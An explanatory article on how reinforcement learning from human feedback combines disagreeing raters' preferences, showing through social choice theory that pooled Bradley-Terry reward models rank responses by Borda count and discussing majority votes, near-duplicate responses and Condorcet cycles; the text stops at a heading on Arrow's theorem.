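# Combining several people's preference judgements into one reward signal

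## How do many people's judgements become one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. People compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a kind tone.

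The people who compare answers disagree with one another, in the best-known case on about a quarter of comparisons, but the model in training receives a single number for each answer. The developers have therefore chosen, knowingly or not, how to combine many opinions into one. Scholars have studied problems of this kind since at least the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind, and call the field social choice theory.

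### The training pipeline

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks. If a contractor called the clips equally good, the team recorded half a vote for each, and it dropped any pair a contractor judged impossible to compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

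OpenAI later applied the method to general requests in ordinary language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the pipeline behind InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, and it is still the usual reference. It has three steps:

1. Raters, the people whose judgements go into training, write good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). Developers train a language model to imitate them. OpenAI had about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 prompts for this step, which produces the starting model.
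2. A model writes several responses to the same prompt and a rater compares them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team broke each ranking up into pairs: six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine. From these pairs a reward model learns to give any prompt and response a single score.
3. The policy, meaning the AI model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here.

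Raters take no part in the third step, so the policy learns about human preferences there only through the score. The results explain the interest in this method. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### From choices to scores

To learn scores from choices, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B*, it puts the chance that a rater prefers *A* at

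$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here *r(x,A)* is the score of response *A*, the sign ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the further *A*'s score rises above *B*'s, the closer the probability comes to 100%. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is similar to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

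Training then means looking for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for it, written out for *N* comparisons, the quantity to minimise is the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset, *y_w* is the response the rater chose, *y_l* is the one the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm.

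Suppose the reward model gives *A* a score of 1.2 and *B* a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted probability that a rater picks *A* is 69%. If the rater does pick *A*, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks *B*, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and an unlikely choice changes them more than a likely one.

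If ten raters judge the same pair, and seven prefer *A* and three prefer *B*, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.7, so the gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85. This single number replaces the ten judgements, and the three votes for *B* affect it only by making it smaller.

This model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that the answers written by raters averaged zero.

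### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chased the score alone would soon write things unlike anything the raters had judged, where the reward model's scores are guesswork. It might also settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

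In this objective π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, and 𝔼 an average over prompts *x* and the responses *y* that the policy writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of drifting. (Some later authors write the price as 1/β, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

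The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward gap is 0.85, as in the seven-to-three split, and the starting model writes *A* and *B* equally often, then with β = 1 the trained policy writes *A* 70% of the time and *B* 30%, which happens to match the raters. With β = 0.1 the odds in favour of *A* become (7/3)^10, or nearly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never writes *B* even though 30% of the raters prefer it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that, through this effect, mistakes in combining raters that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

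Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution can be inverted, so that a policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, imply a score for every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts those scores into the logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and still merges the raters.

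### Where the judgements merge

Combining raters' judgements is partly like holding an election, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists differences. Voters usually face a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks all of them. Each rater sees only a small part of an endless supply of prompts and responses, and different raters see different parts. The result must also be a function that can score responses nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into generalising from judged responses to new ones and aggregating the judgements of people who disagree. In their reading, RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalisation as of 2024.

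Aggregation goes on regardless, and it can happen at four points.

Developers first influence the reward when they hire raters, because that choice determines whose opinions can count. Their instructions to the raters also influence it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guidelines for their contractors and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model therefore reflects the researchers' preferences as well.

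A developer who has several judgements of the same item can take a majority vote and keep only the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately and treat the rest of the information as noise. In the seven-to-three example, the dataset then records only that *A* beats *B*, just as it would after a ten-to-nothing split. For that pair alone, the loss is no longer lowest at a gap of 0.85. It keeps falling as the scores move apart, and only the other data and the limits of the network stop them.

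Without a vote, the training loss combines the raters' judgements. It adds up a term for every label, and a standard reward model receives no information about which rater made which choice. This happens even when no two raters see the same pair. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so its dataset seldom recorded two people disagreeing about the same one. Raters can still disagree across similar prompts. One might prefer a cautious answer to a medical question and another a blunt answer to a similar question, and the model is trained to give scores that fit both as well as possible. Under idealised conditions, this pooling gives the same ranking of responses as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

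Where raters give graded scores, a developer can average them. NVIDIA did this for two open datasets, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five raters judged each item. To limit the influence of outliers, NVIDIA's researchers averaged only the three scores closest to one another, then rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five raters score a pair on a scale where 3 means the first response is much better and −3 means the second is, and they answer 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3. Averaging only the three closest scores gives 2.33, so the item goes into training as a clear win for the first response. Averaging all five would have given 0.4, which rounds to a tie. Two of the five raters preferred the second response, one of them strongly, but the final label ignores their scores. Dropping outliers is sound when the odd score comes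 from a rater who misread the question, but it is harder to defend when it discards the judgements of 40% of the raters.

### Order and intensity

A ranking puts options in order, such as *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*. A utility function also measures how much better *A* is than *B* for a particular person. When a rater picks one of two responses, the choice shows only which one they prefer.

Losing the intensity of people's preferences can change which response looks best. Imagine a response with a joke in it and the same response without. If seven raters find the joke mildly amusing and three find it insulting, the data favor the joke seven to three. The result would be the same if seven people loved it and three barely noticed. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly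 between two camps with strong opposing views.

A reward gap can reflect how strongly one rater prefers a response or how many raters prefer it. A single rater who picks *A* on seven occasions out of ten probably sees little difference between the two responses, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a small gap of 0.85. But the gap is the same when seven people always pick *A* and three always pick *B*. In that case it is the logarithm of the ratio of seven people to three, and all ten may have strong preferences.

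Many developers ask raters how much better one response is than another. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that raters for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale, from one response being far better to the other being far better. He adds that in practice almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss, so the reward model usually isn't trained on how strong each preference was.

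In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among uncertain prospects obey four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The axioms include completeness (the person can compare any two options) and transitivity (whoever prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*). Lambert considers this the result that RLHF relies on, and thinks essentially none of its conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift over time, depend on how a question is framed and are sometimes circular. An earlier paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), attributes this problem to RLHF's use of optimisation methods from control engineering, where the quantity being minimised, such as energy use, is stable and has a definite minimum. Preferences have neither property.

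"Essentially none" is probably too harsh for everyday comparisons. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another nearly three-quarters of the time, compared with half for random choices, so their judgements contained something stable to measure. But choosing between two finished responses shows only which one a rater prefers, not by how much, even if the rater satisfies every axiom. The theorem infers the strength of preferences from choices between gambles, which RLHF raters do not normally face.

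### Mistakes or different values

Whether merging raters' judgements does harm depends on why the raters disagree. They may be looking for the same answer and sometimes get it wrong, or they may want different things.

Early work on the method treated disagreement between raters as error about a right answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. That is reasonable for backflips, since few people disagree strongly about what counts as one. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* applies the same view to general conversation. It justifies excluding some disputed items by saying that raters' answers do not allow a confident estimate of the "ground-truth preference", which presupposes that there is one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drops items on which even the three closest scores are more than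 two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The filter does not distinguish between these two very different causes.

An agreement rate cannot show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if every question had one right answer and each rater independently missed it 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). It would also result if nobody made mistakes and the population split 84 to 16 on every question, or if raters were unanimous on 46% of the questions and evenly divided on the others.

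The remedy differs between these cases. If the 16% are mistakes, more raters help: a majority of three is wrong only about 7% of the time, and a majority of five about 3%. If the 16% are people with other values, then by the same arithmetic a vote of three overrules them 93% of the time and a vote of five 97% of the time. Adding raters makes the minority more likely to be overruled without making the result more correct. Asking the same rater the same question twice can help distinguish the cases, since careless mistakes should often change the second time and convictions should not. Standard preference datasets seldom include such repeats.

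Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a loss that pooled their raters' labels, but wrote that training towards the average rater may be undesirable where raters disagree. They gave the example of text that mostly affects a minority group, whose members' judgements might deserve extra weight. They also thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

### What human preferences are still for

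Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, they can check automatically whether a result is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems. Some preference pairs no longer need a human rater either. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction to write in lower case with one that ignores it, and use a few lines of code to pick the winner. Lambert reports that in such narrow areas, automatic pairs can work better than human judgements of quality. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses according to written criteria.

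Laboratories' own documents show that they still use human preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave, and lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. It also states that paid crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data, and Google (2026) gives the same list in a July summary of Gemini's training data. Customers can also tune Gemini models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains.

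It is hard for outsiders to tell how much these comparisons count relative to the other signals. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of this stage of training, and names NVIDIA's datasets as the best of the few open examples. He notes that because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

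With written principles and AI feedback, whoever writes the principles still has to combine people's views. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the product of combining preferences, one level up. Automatic checks remove the need to combine views, but only for questions with an answer to check. Human raters still have to judge poems, tone, advice and contested subjects, where a disagreement is least likely to mean that somebody made a mistake.

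## Which voting rule does a pooled reward model apply?

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the voting rule now called the Borda count in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks all the candidates, a candidate earns one point for each rival the voter ranks below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of three candidates, where a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A candidate's Borda score is its points divided by the most it could have earned. For a response, this score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

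Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to one prompt. Fifty-five rank *A* first, *B* second and *C* third, and the other 45 rank *B* first, *C* second and *A* third. Out of a possible 200 points, *A* earns 110, *B* earns 145 and *C* earns 45, so their Borda scores are 0.55, 0.725 and 0.225. *B* wins, yet *A* would beat either of the others by 55 to 45 in a direct vote.

A reward model fitted to these raters' pooled comparisons also ranks *B* first, because the standard training loss implicitly implements the Borda count.

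### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

The proof idealises training in three ways. The reward model can give each response any score, whereas a real network's scores depend on one another, which causes other failures. The developers have enough comparisons to know every preference share exactly. They also draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same source.

For one prompt, let *P(y ≻ z)* be the preference share of *y* over *z*, meaning the fraction of raters who prefer *y*, and let *D* be the distribution from which the developers draw responses. The logistic loss, averaged over raters and pairs, is

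$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

For any pair, the raters who choose *y* add one term to this loss and the raters who choose *z* add another. A small increase in *r(y)* shrinks the term for *y* and enlarges the term for *z*. Since the two shares add up to one, the derivative for the pair simplifies to

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)$$

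which is the share of wins that the model predicts for *y* minus the share that *y* really gets. At the minimum of the loss the derivative with respect to *r(y)* is zero, so these errors must cancel out over all the opponents that *y* meets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

Let *f(t)* be the average of σ(*t* − *r(z)*) over *z*, which is the average win rate the model would predict for a response with score *t*. The logistic function always increases, so *f* does too. The equation above becomes Borda(*y*) = *f*(*r(y)*), with the same *f* for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

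Halpern and colleagues give the argument in this form. It nowhere assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, and for the 100 raters it does not. With *A*'s score set to 0, the best fit gives *B* a score of 0.53 and *C* a score of −0.99. Those scores reproduce every response's average win rate and get all three individual comparisons wrong:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
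|---|---|---|
| *A* against *B* | 55% | 37% |
| *A* against *C* | 55% | 73% |
| *B* against *C* | 100% | 82% |

For *A*, the predictions of 37% and 73% average 55%, as the theorem requires. But the model predicts that 63% of raters would choose *B* over *A*, when only 45% would. No three scores could match all the shares, because *A* would have to score slightly higher than both *B* and *C* while *B* scored far higher than *C*. With β = 0.1, a policy that initially wrote *A* and *B* equally often ends up writing *B* about 200 times as often as *A*.

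Sometimes the loss has no minimum. If one response wins every comparison, training can keep raising its score indefinitely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that a unique finite fit exists, apart from the arbitrary zero point, if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The 100 raters' comparisons meet this condition because *C* sometimes beats *A*, *A* sometimes beats *B*, and *B* always beats *C*. When the condition fails, developers can add a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2)·Σ*r(y)*². This adds λ*r(y)* to the left side of the equation for the Borda score. Because that term increases with *r(y)*, the ranking still follows Borda.

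Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same rule. If developers draw the responses for comparison from the starting model, DPO multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score. *Aggregation*, which gives this result, describes the factor as proportional to the score, but with β = 1 the factor for *B* in the example is 1.70 times the factor for *A*, while *B*'s Borda score is only 1.32 times as high.

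### From chess tournaments to AI training

The mathematics is much older than its use in AI. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo published a method for estimating the strengths of chess players. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts that he looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable, and that he tried the method on the 1924 New York tournament. Bradley and Terry rediscovered his model in 1952, as did Ford in 1957.

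In a round-robin tournament, every player meets every other equally often. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a familiar result that the fitted strengths then rank the players by their win-loss records. A player's share of wins is a Borda score, with games in place of votes.

*A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) brought Zermelo's method back to elections, using it to turn voters' rankings into ratings of the candidates. In *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the statement closest to the modern theorem. Earlier writers, from Zermelo to Thomas Jech in 1983, had derived the equation between predicted and actual win rates by assuming that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the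 results. Under that assumption every player has a true strength, so it's no surprise that two reasonable methods agree on the order. The theorem becomes interesting when no true strengths exist, as with 55 raters who hold one order and 45 who hold another.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to AI training, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar findings from 2014. They proved it for what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In a well-known Anthropic dataset, some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels combines the two goals by Borda count, just as it combines different raters' preferences.

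They also tried standard training on artificial data, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the options. Everyone ranked the numbers below 0.8 by size. Half the population ranked the numbers from 0.8 upwards above all the others, and the other half ranked them below. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, which are roughly one half for the contested numbers. This is a clean test of the theorem, but an easy one, because the options vary along a single dimension and comparisons are plentiful, neither of which is true of text.

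If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted rewards can stop matching the Borda ranking. If the developers of the 100-rater dataset collected comparisons of *A* with *B* and *A* with *C*, but never *B* with *C*, the best fit would put *A* first and leave *B* and *C* tied 0.20 below it, even though all 100 raters prefer *B* to *C*. *Aggregation* warns that real pipelines may collect too many comparisons of certain kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and may send different pairs to different groups of raters. A response's Borda score then depends on who judged it and which responses it was compared with. The chapter also requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, but the proof shows that this is unnecessary.

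### Broad acceptability or majority rule

One argument for a reward that favours *B* is that nobody ranks *B* last, while 45 raters rank *A* last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses and marks down polarising ones. That is attractive for an AI model that gives much the same answer to millions of people. A developer may reasonably prefer an answer that everyone finds at least passable to one that slightly more than half find best and the rest find worst.

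The rule also partly reflects how far apart a rater places two responses. The 55 who prefer *A* to *B* put them next to each other, while the 45 who prefer *B* put *C* in between. *A*'s supporters therefore contribute 55 places (55 × 1) and *B*'s contribute 90 (45 × 2). *Aggregation* presents this sensitivity as a trade-off for a consistent ranking. Borda meets a weakened version of a classic fairness condition, which lets the choice between two options depend on how many others each voter places between them.

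This protection for minorities has limits. If *A*'s camp grew from 55 raters to 70, *A*'s Borda score would be 0.70 and *B*'s 0.65, so *A* would win even though 30 raters still ranked it last. In this example, *A* needs just over two-thirds of the raters to win, instead of just over half. Halpern and colleagues also repeat an old complaint that Borda rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer that delights some readers and annoys others can lose to one that nobody minds.

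The case for *A* is that more people want it. A response that beats every other by majority in direct comparison is called a Condorcet winner, and many people think a fair rule should always choose one if it exists. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival, and their dispute continues today. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, whose case for Borda's rule it describes as arguably the most vigorous and systematic ever made.

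*B* also wins only because *C* is on the list, even though every rater thinks *C* is worse than *B*. Without *C*, *A* wins by 0.55 to 0.45. That may be tolerable in an election, where the list of candidates is public and the same for everyone, but in training *C* is on the list because a language model happened to write it. The number of places between *A* and *B* is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. This considerably weakens the argument for *B*, but it does not refute the underlying idea that a narrow majority should not always get its way.

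Raters can also exploit *C*. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda people may gain by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of *A*'s 55 supporters falsely claimed to prefer *C* to *B*, *B*'s Borda score would fall from 0.725 to 0.545, and *A* would win. Contractors who see random pairs and never meet would struggle to arrange this, but an organised group of users with access to a feedback button might manage it.

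### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues note that taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the voting rule. If all 100 raters vote on every pair, the dataset records that *A* always beats *B*, *A* always beats *C*, and *B* always beats *C*. The theorem still holds, but the preference shares that go into it are now all 0 or 1. A response's Borda score becomes the share of its contests that it wins: 1 for *A*, 0.5 for *B* and 0 for *C*. Ranking by contests won is the Copeland rule. It always puts a Condorcet winner first, so here it picks *A*. (It also creates the case in which one response never loses, so training needs the penalty on large scores.)

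The Copeland rule ignores margins, so *B*'s unanimous victory over *C* counts the same as *A*'s ten-vote victory over *B*. If six raters moved from *A*'s camp to *B*'s, *A* would drop from two victories to none, but its Borda score would fall only from 0.55 to 0.49.

Real panels are much smaller than 100, which can change the result. Suppose a developer asks three raters, drawn at random, to vote on each item. *A* beats *B* in about 57% of those votes and beats *C* equally often, while *B* beats *C* every time. The Borda scores of the resulting labels are about 0.57 for *A* and 0.71 for *B*, so the reward still favours *B*. *A* overtakes *B* only when at least 19 raters vote on each item. A developer who takes majority votes from three or five raters per item is therefore using a rule somewhere between Borda on the original opinions and Copeland.

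Developers can choose the rule themselves instead of leaving it to the loss function. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the preference shares alone are enough to compute both Borda and Copeland, so a developer could estimate the shares first and then decide how to combine them. Other rules need more information, such as a rule that counts first choices. Suppose two raters rank three responses *B*, *A*, *C* and *C*, *A*, *B*, and another two rank them *A*, *B*, *C* and *C*, *B*, *A*. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so the preference shares are identical, but the first choices differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, among the rules that award points by rank, Borda is the only one that can be computed from preference shares.

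### Which responses are in the pool

A response's Borda score is its average win rate over its opponents, so it can change when the set of opponents changes. Suppose the language model writes eight near-copies of *B* that differ only in a synonym or the order of sentences. Raters split evenly between any two versions of *B* and treat each version like the original when they compare it with *A* or *C*. *A* still wins 55% of its comparisons with every opponent, so its score stays at 0.55. *B* now has ten opponents. It gets 0.45 against *A*, 1 against *C* and 0.5 against each of its eight copies, a total of 5.45, so its score falls to 0.545. *A* now wins, although no rater's preferences have changed.

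*A* scores 0.05 higher than *B* against *A*, *B* or any copy of them, and *B* scores 0.45 higher than *A* against *C*. *B* therefore has the higher Borda score exactly when *C* and its copies make up more than a tenth of the pool. With three responses, *C* makes up a third of the pool, so *B* wins. With eight copies of *B* added, *C* is one response in eleven, so *A* wins. Adding eight copies of *A* instead would have had the same effect, while adding copies of *C* would have increased *B*'s lead.

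If the developers sample the responses to be compared from the language model itself, whether *A* or *B* wins depends on how often that model writes something like *C*. If a newer model rarely produced such a poor response, *A* would win, even with the same raters and opinions.

Near-copies are rare in elections but common in generated text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few main ideas, each appearing in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of versions of an idea that reach the raters depends more on sampling and filtering than on what anyone prefers. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models get better at paraphrasing fluently.

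Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding even an exact copy of a response can change which response standard reward learning ranks first. In their example, three groups of raters, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, judge responses *a*, *b* and *c*. Response *a* has the highest Borda total, 1.59 to *b*'s 1.50. Adding an exact copy of *c*, which is in last place, puts *b* ahead by 2.14 to 2.04. The copy helps *b* because *b* wins 64% of its comparisons with *c*, while *a* wins only 45%.

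Such duplication may be accidental, but Procaccia and colleagues also mention deliberate manipulation. Someone who can add responses to the pool may be able to change which response wins without influencing any rater.

### Giving near-copies less weight

Developers can find exact copies and merge their data. Near-copies are harder, because there is no natural point at which two similar texts stop being the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues deal with them by changing the loss. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. In practice the point is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Each response *y* then receives a weight *w(y)*, equal to the fraction of the whole space that lies nearer to *y* than to any other response in the dataset. The weights add up to one, and they enter the loss like this:

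$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

A comparison between two unusual responses counts for much more than one between two responses from crowded regions. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square that has responses at three of its corners. The two responses at opposite corners get 0.375 each and the one between them gets 0.25. If a near-copy is added beside one of the opposite corners, it gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. This uneven split hardly matters, since raters treat the two almost identically. Together they have 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the other two responses lose only a little.

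The weighted loss still ranks responses by Borda score, except that each opponent now counts according to its weight. If the nine versions of *B* share a third of the total weight and *A* and *C* have a third each, *B* wins again. Its weighted score is 0.65 and *A*'s is 0.533, exactly as if the copies did not exist. (Both figures count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, which is why they differ from 0.725 and 0.55. The convention does not affect the order.)

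Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for this loss and any positive tolerance, adding a new response close enough to an existing one changes none of the existing rewards by more than the tolerance. The new response's reward also stays within the tolerance of its neighbour's. In their proof, the bound on the change shrinks with the square root of the distance between the two responses, so halving the tolerance requires the new response to be four times as close. The proof assumes that every rater's opinion changes smoothly with distance and that the dataset reflects the true preference shares for every pair of responses.

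They tested the method on a single request, "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance and to simulate the raters. Of the simulated raters, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were similar but not identical to the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

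With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after restaurants were added. This happened because 70% of the raters prefer art to food but only 40% prefer romance to food, so each additional food-like alternative raises art's reward relative to romance's. With the weighted loss, each of the three topics had roughly the same reward in both datasets.

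The experiment confirms that the effect can persist in a trained network when each response appears in only one comparison, a case the theory does not cover. It doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. The raters were not human, and the researchers chose the raters' tastes and the topics so that the problem would appear. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

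The weights also depend on how similarity is defined, which means choosing an embedding, a distance measure and a space of possible responses. In the main Paris experiment, that space was a cube in the high-dimensional embedding space, and Procaccia and colleagues concede that many points in it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. A response can therefore gain weight because it is the closest one to a large region that contains no sensible text. A second, narrower choice of space also gave stable results, which is reassuring for that one prompt. Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed different weights for the same problem.

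The distance between two texts can understate or overstate how much they differ in meaning. Two answers about a medicine may differ in only one digit of the dose and so have nearly identical embeddings, though any informed rater would see one as correct and the other as dangerous. The loss would treat them as near-copies and make them share their weight. Conversely, a short answer and a long one may make the same point but have embeddings that are far apart. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

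That specification determines which answer wins among the 100 raters. *B* wins if the region around *C* has more than a tenth of the total weight, and *A* wins if it has less. With the weighted loss, the result no longer depends on accidents of sampling, and whoever chose the measure of similarity decides the winner.

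## What happens when the group's preferences run in a circle?

Suppose three raters each rank three responses to the same prompt. The first rater's order is *A*, *B*, *C*, the second's is *B*, *C*, *A* and the third's is *C*, *A*, *B*. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer *A* to *B*, two prefer *B* to *C*, and two prefer *C* to *A*. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

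No set of scores can match these majorities. *A* would have to score higher than *B*, *B* higher than *C*, and *C* higher than *A*, so *A* would have to score higher than itself. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons still produces scores. Each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half and get the same reward. The fitted Bradley-Terry model then predicts 50% for every pair, although two-thirds of the raters prefer one response in each pair. A developer who saw only the rewards could not tell these raters from three people with no preferences.

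Equal rewards leave the policy writing *A*, *B* and *C* in the same proportions as the starting model, but the rewards are equal only if the groups are exactly the same size. Suppose that of 100 raters, 36 hold the first order, 33 the second and 31 the third. The majorities still run in a circle: 67% prefer *A* to *B*, 69% prefer *B* to *C*, and 64% prefer *C* to *A*. But the Borda scores are now 0.515, 0.51 and 0.475, so *A* comes first and *C* last. The reward gap between *A* and *C* is only 0.11, but with β = 0.1, a policy that started out writing them equally often ends up writing *A* nearly three times as often as *C*, even though 64% of the raters prefer *C*.

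### Votes and averages

Majority voting can destroy transitivity even when every voter's own preferences are transitive. Averaging numerical utilities cannot. Suppose the three raters score the responses from 0 to 10, on a scale that means the same thing to all of them:

| Rater | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 6.3 | 4 |

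The averages put *B* first, *A* second and *C* third. They could not have formed a circle, because any list of numbers can be sorted from highest to lowest.

If the first rater had given *B* a 1 instead of a 9, that rater's ranking and every pairwise choice would be the same. But *B*'s average would drop to 3.7, and the order would become *A*, *C*, *B*. The same choices can therefore go with different winners when scores are averaged. Averaging requires knowing the strength of each preference, which choices do not show, and a scale that is comparable between people.

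A developer trains a reward model on raters' choices, but the model outputs numerical scores. A ranking by score is always transitive, so the model's ranking is no evidence that the raters' majority preferences were transitive too.

### Arrow's theorem

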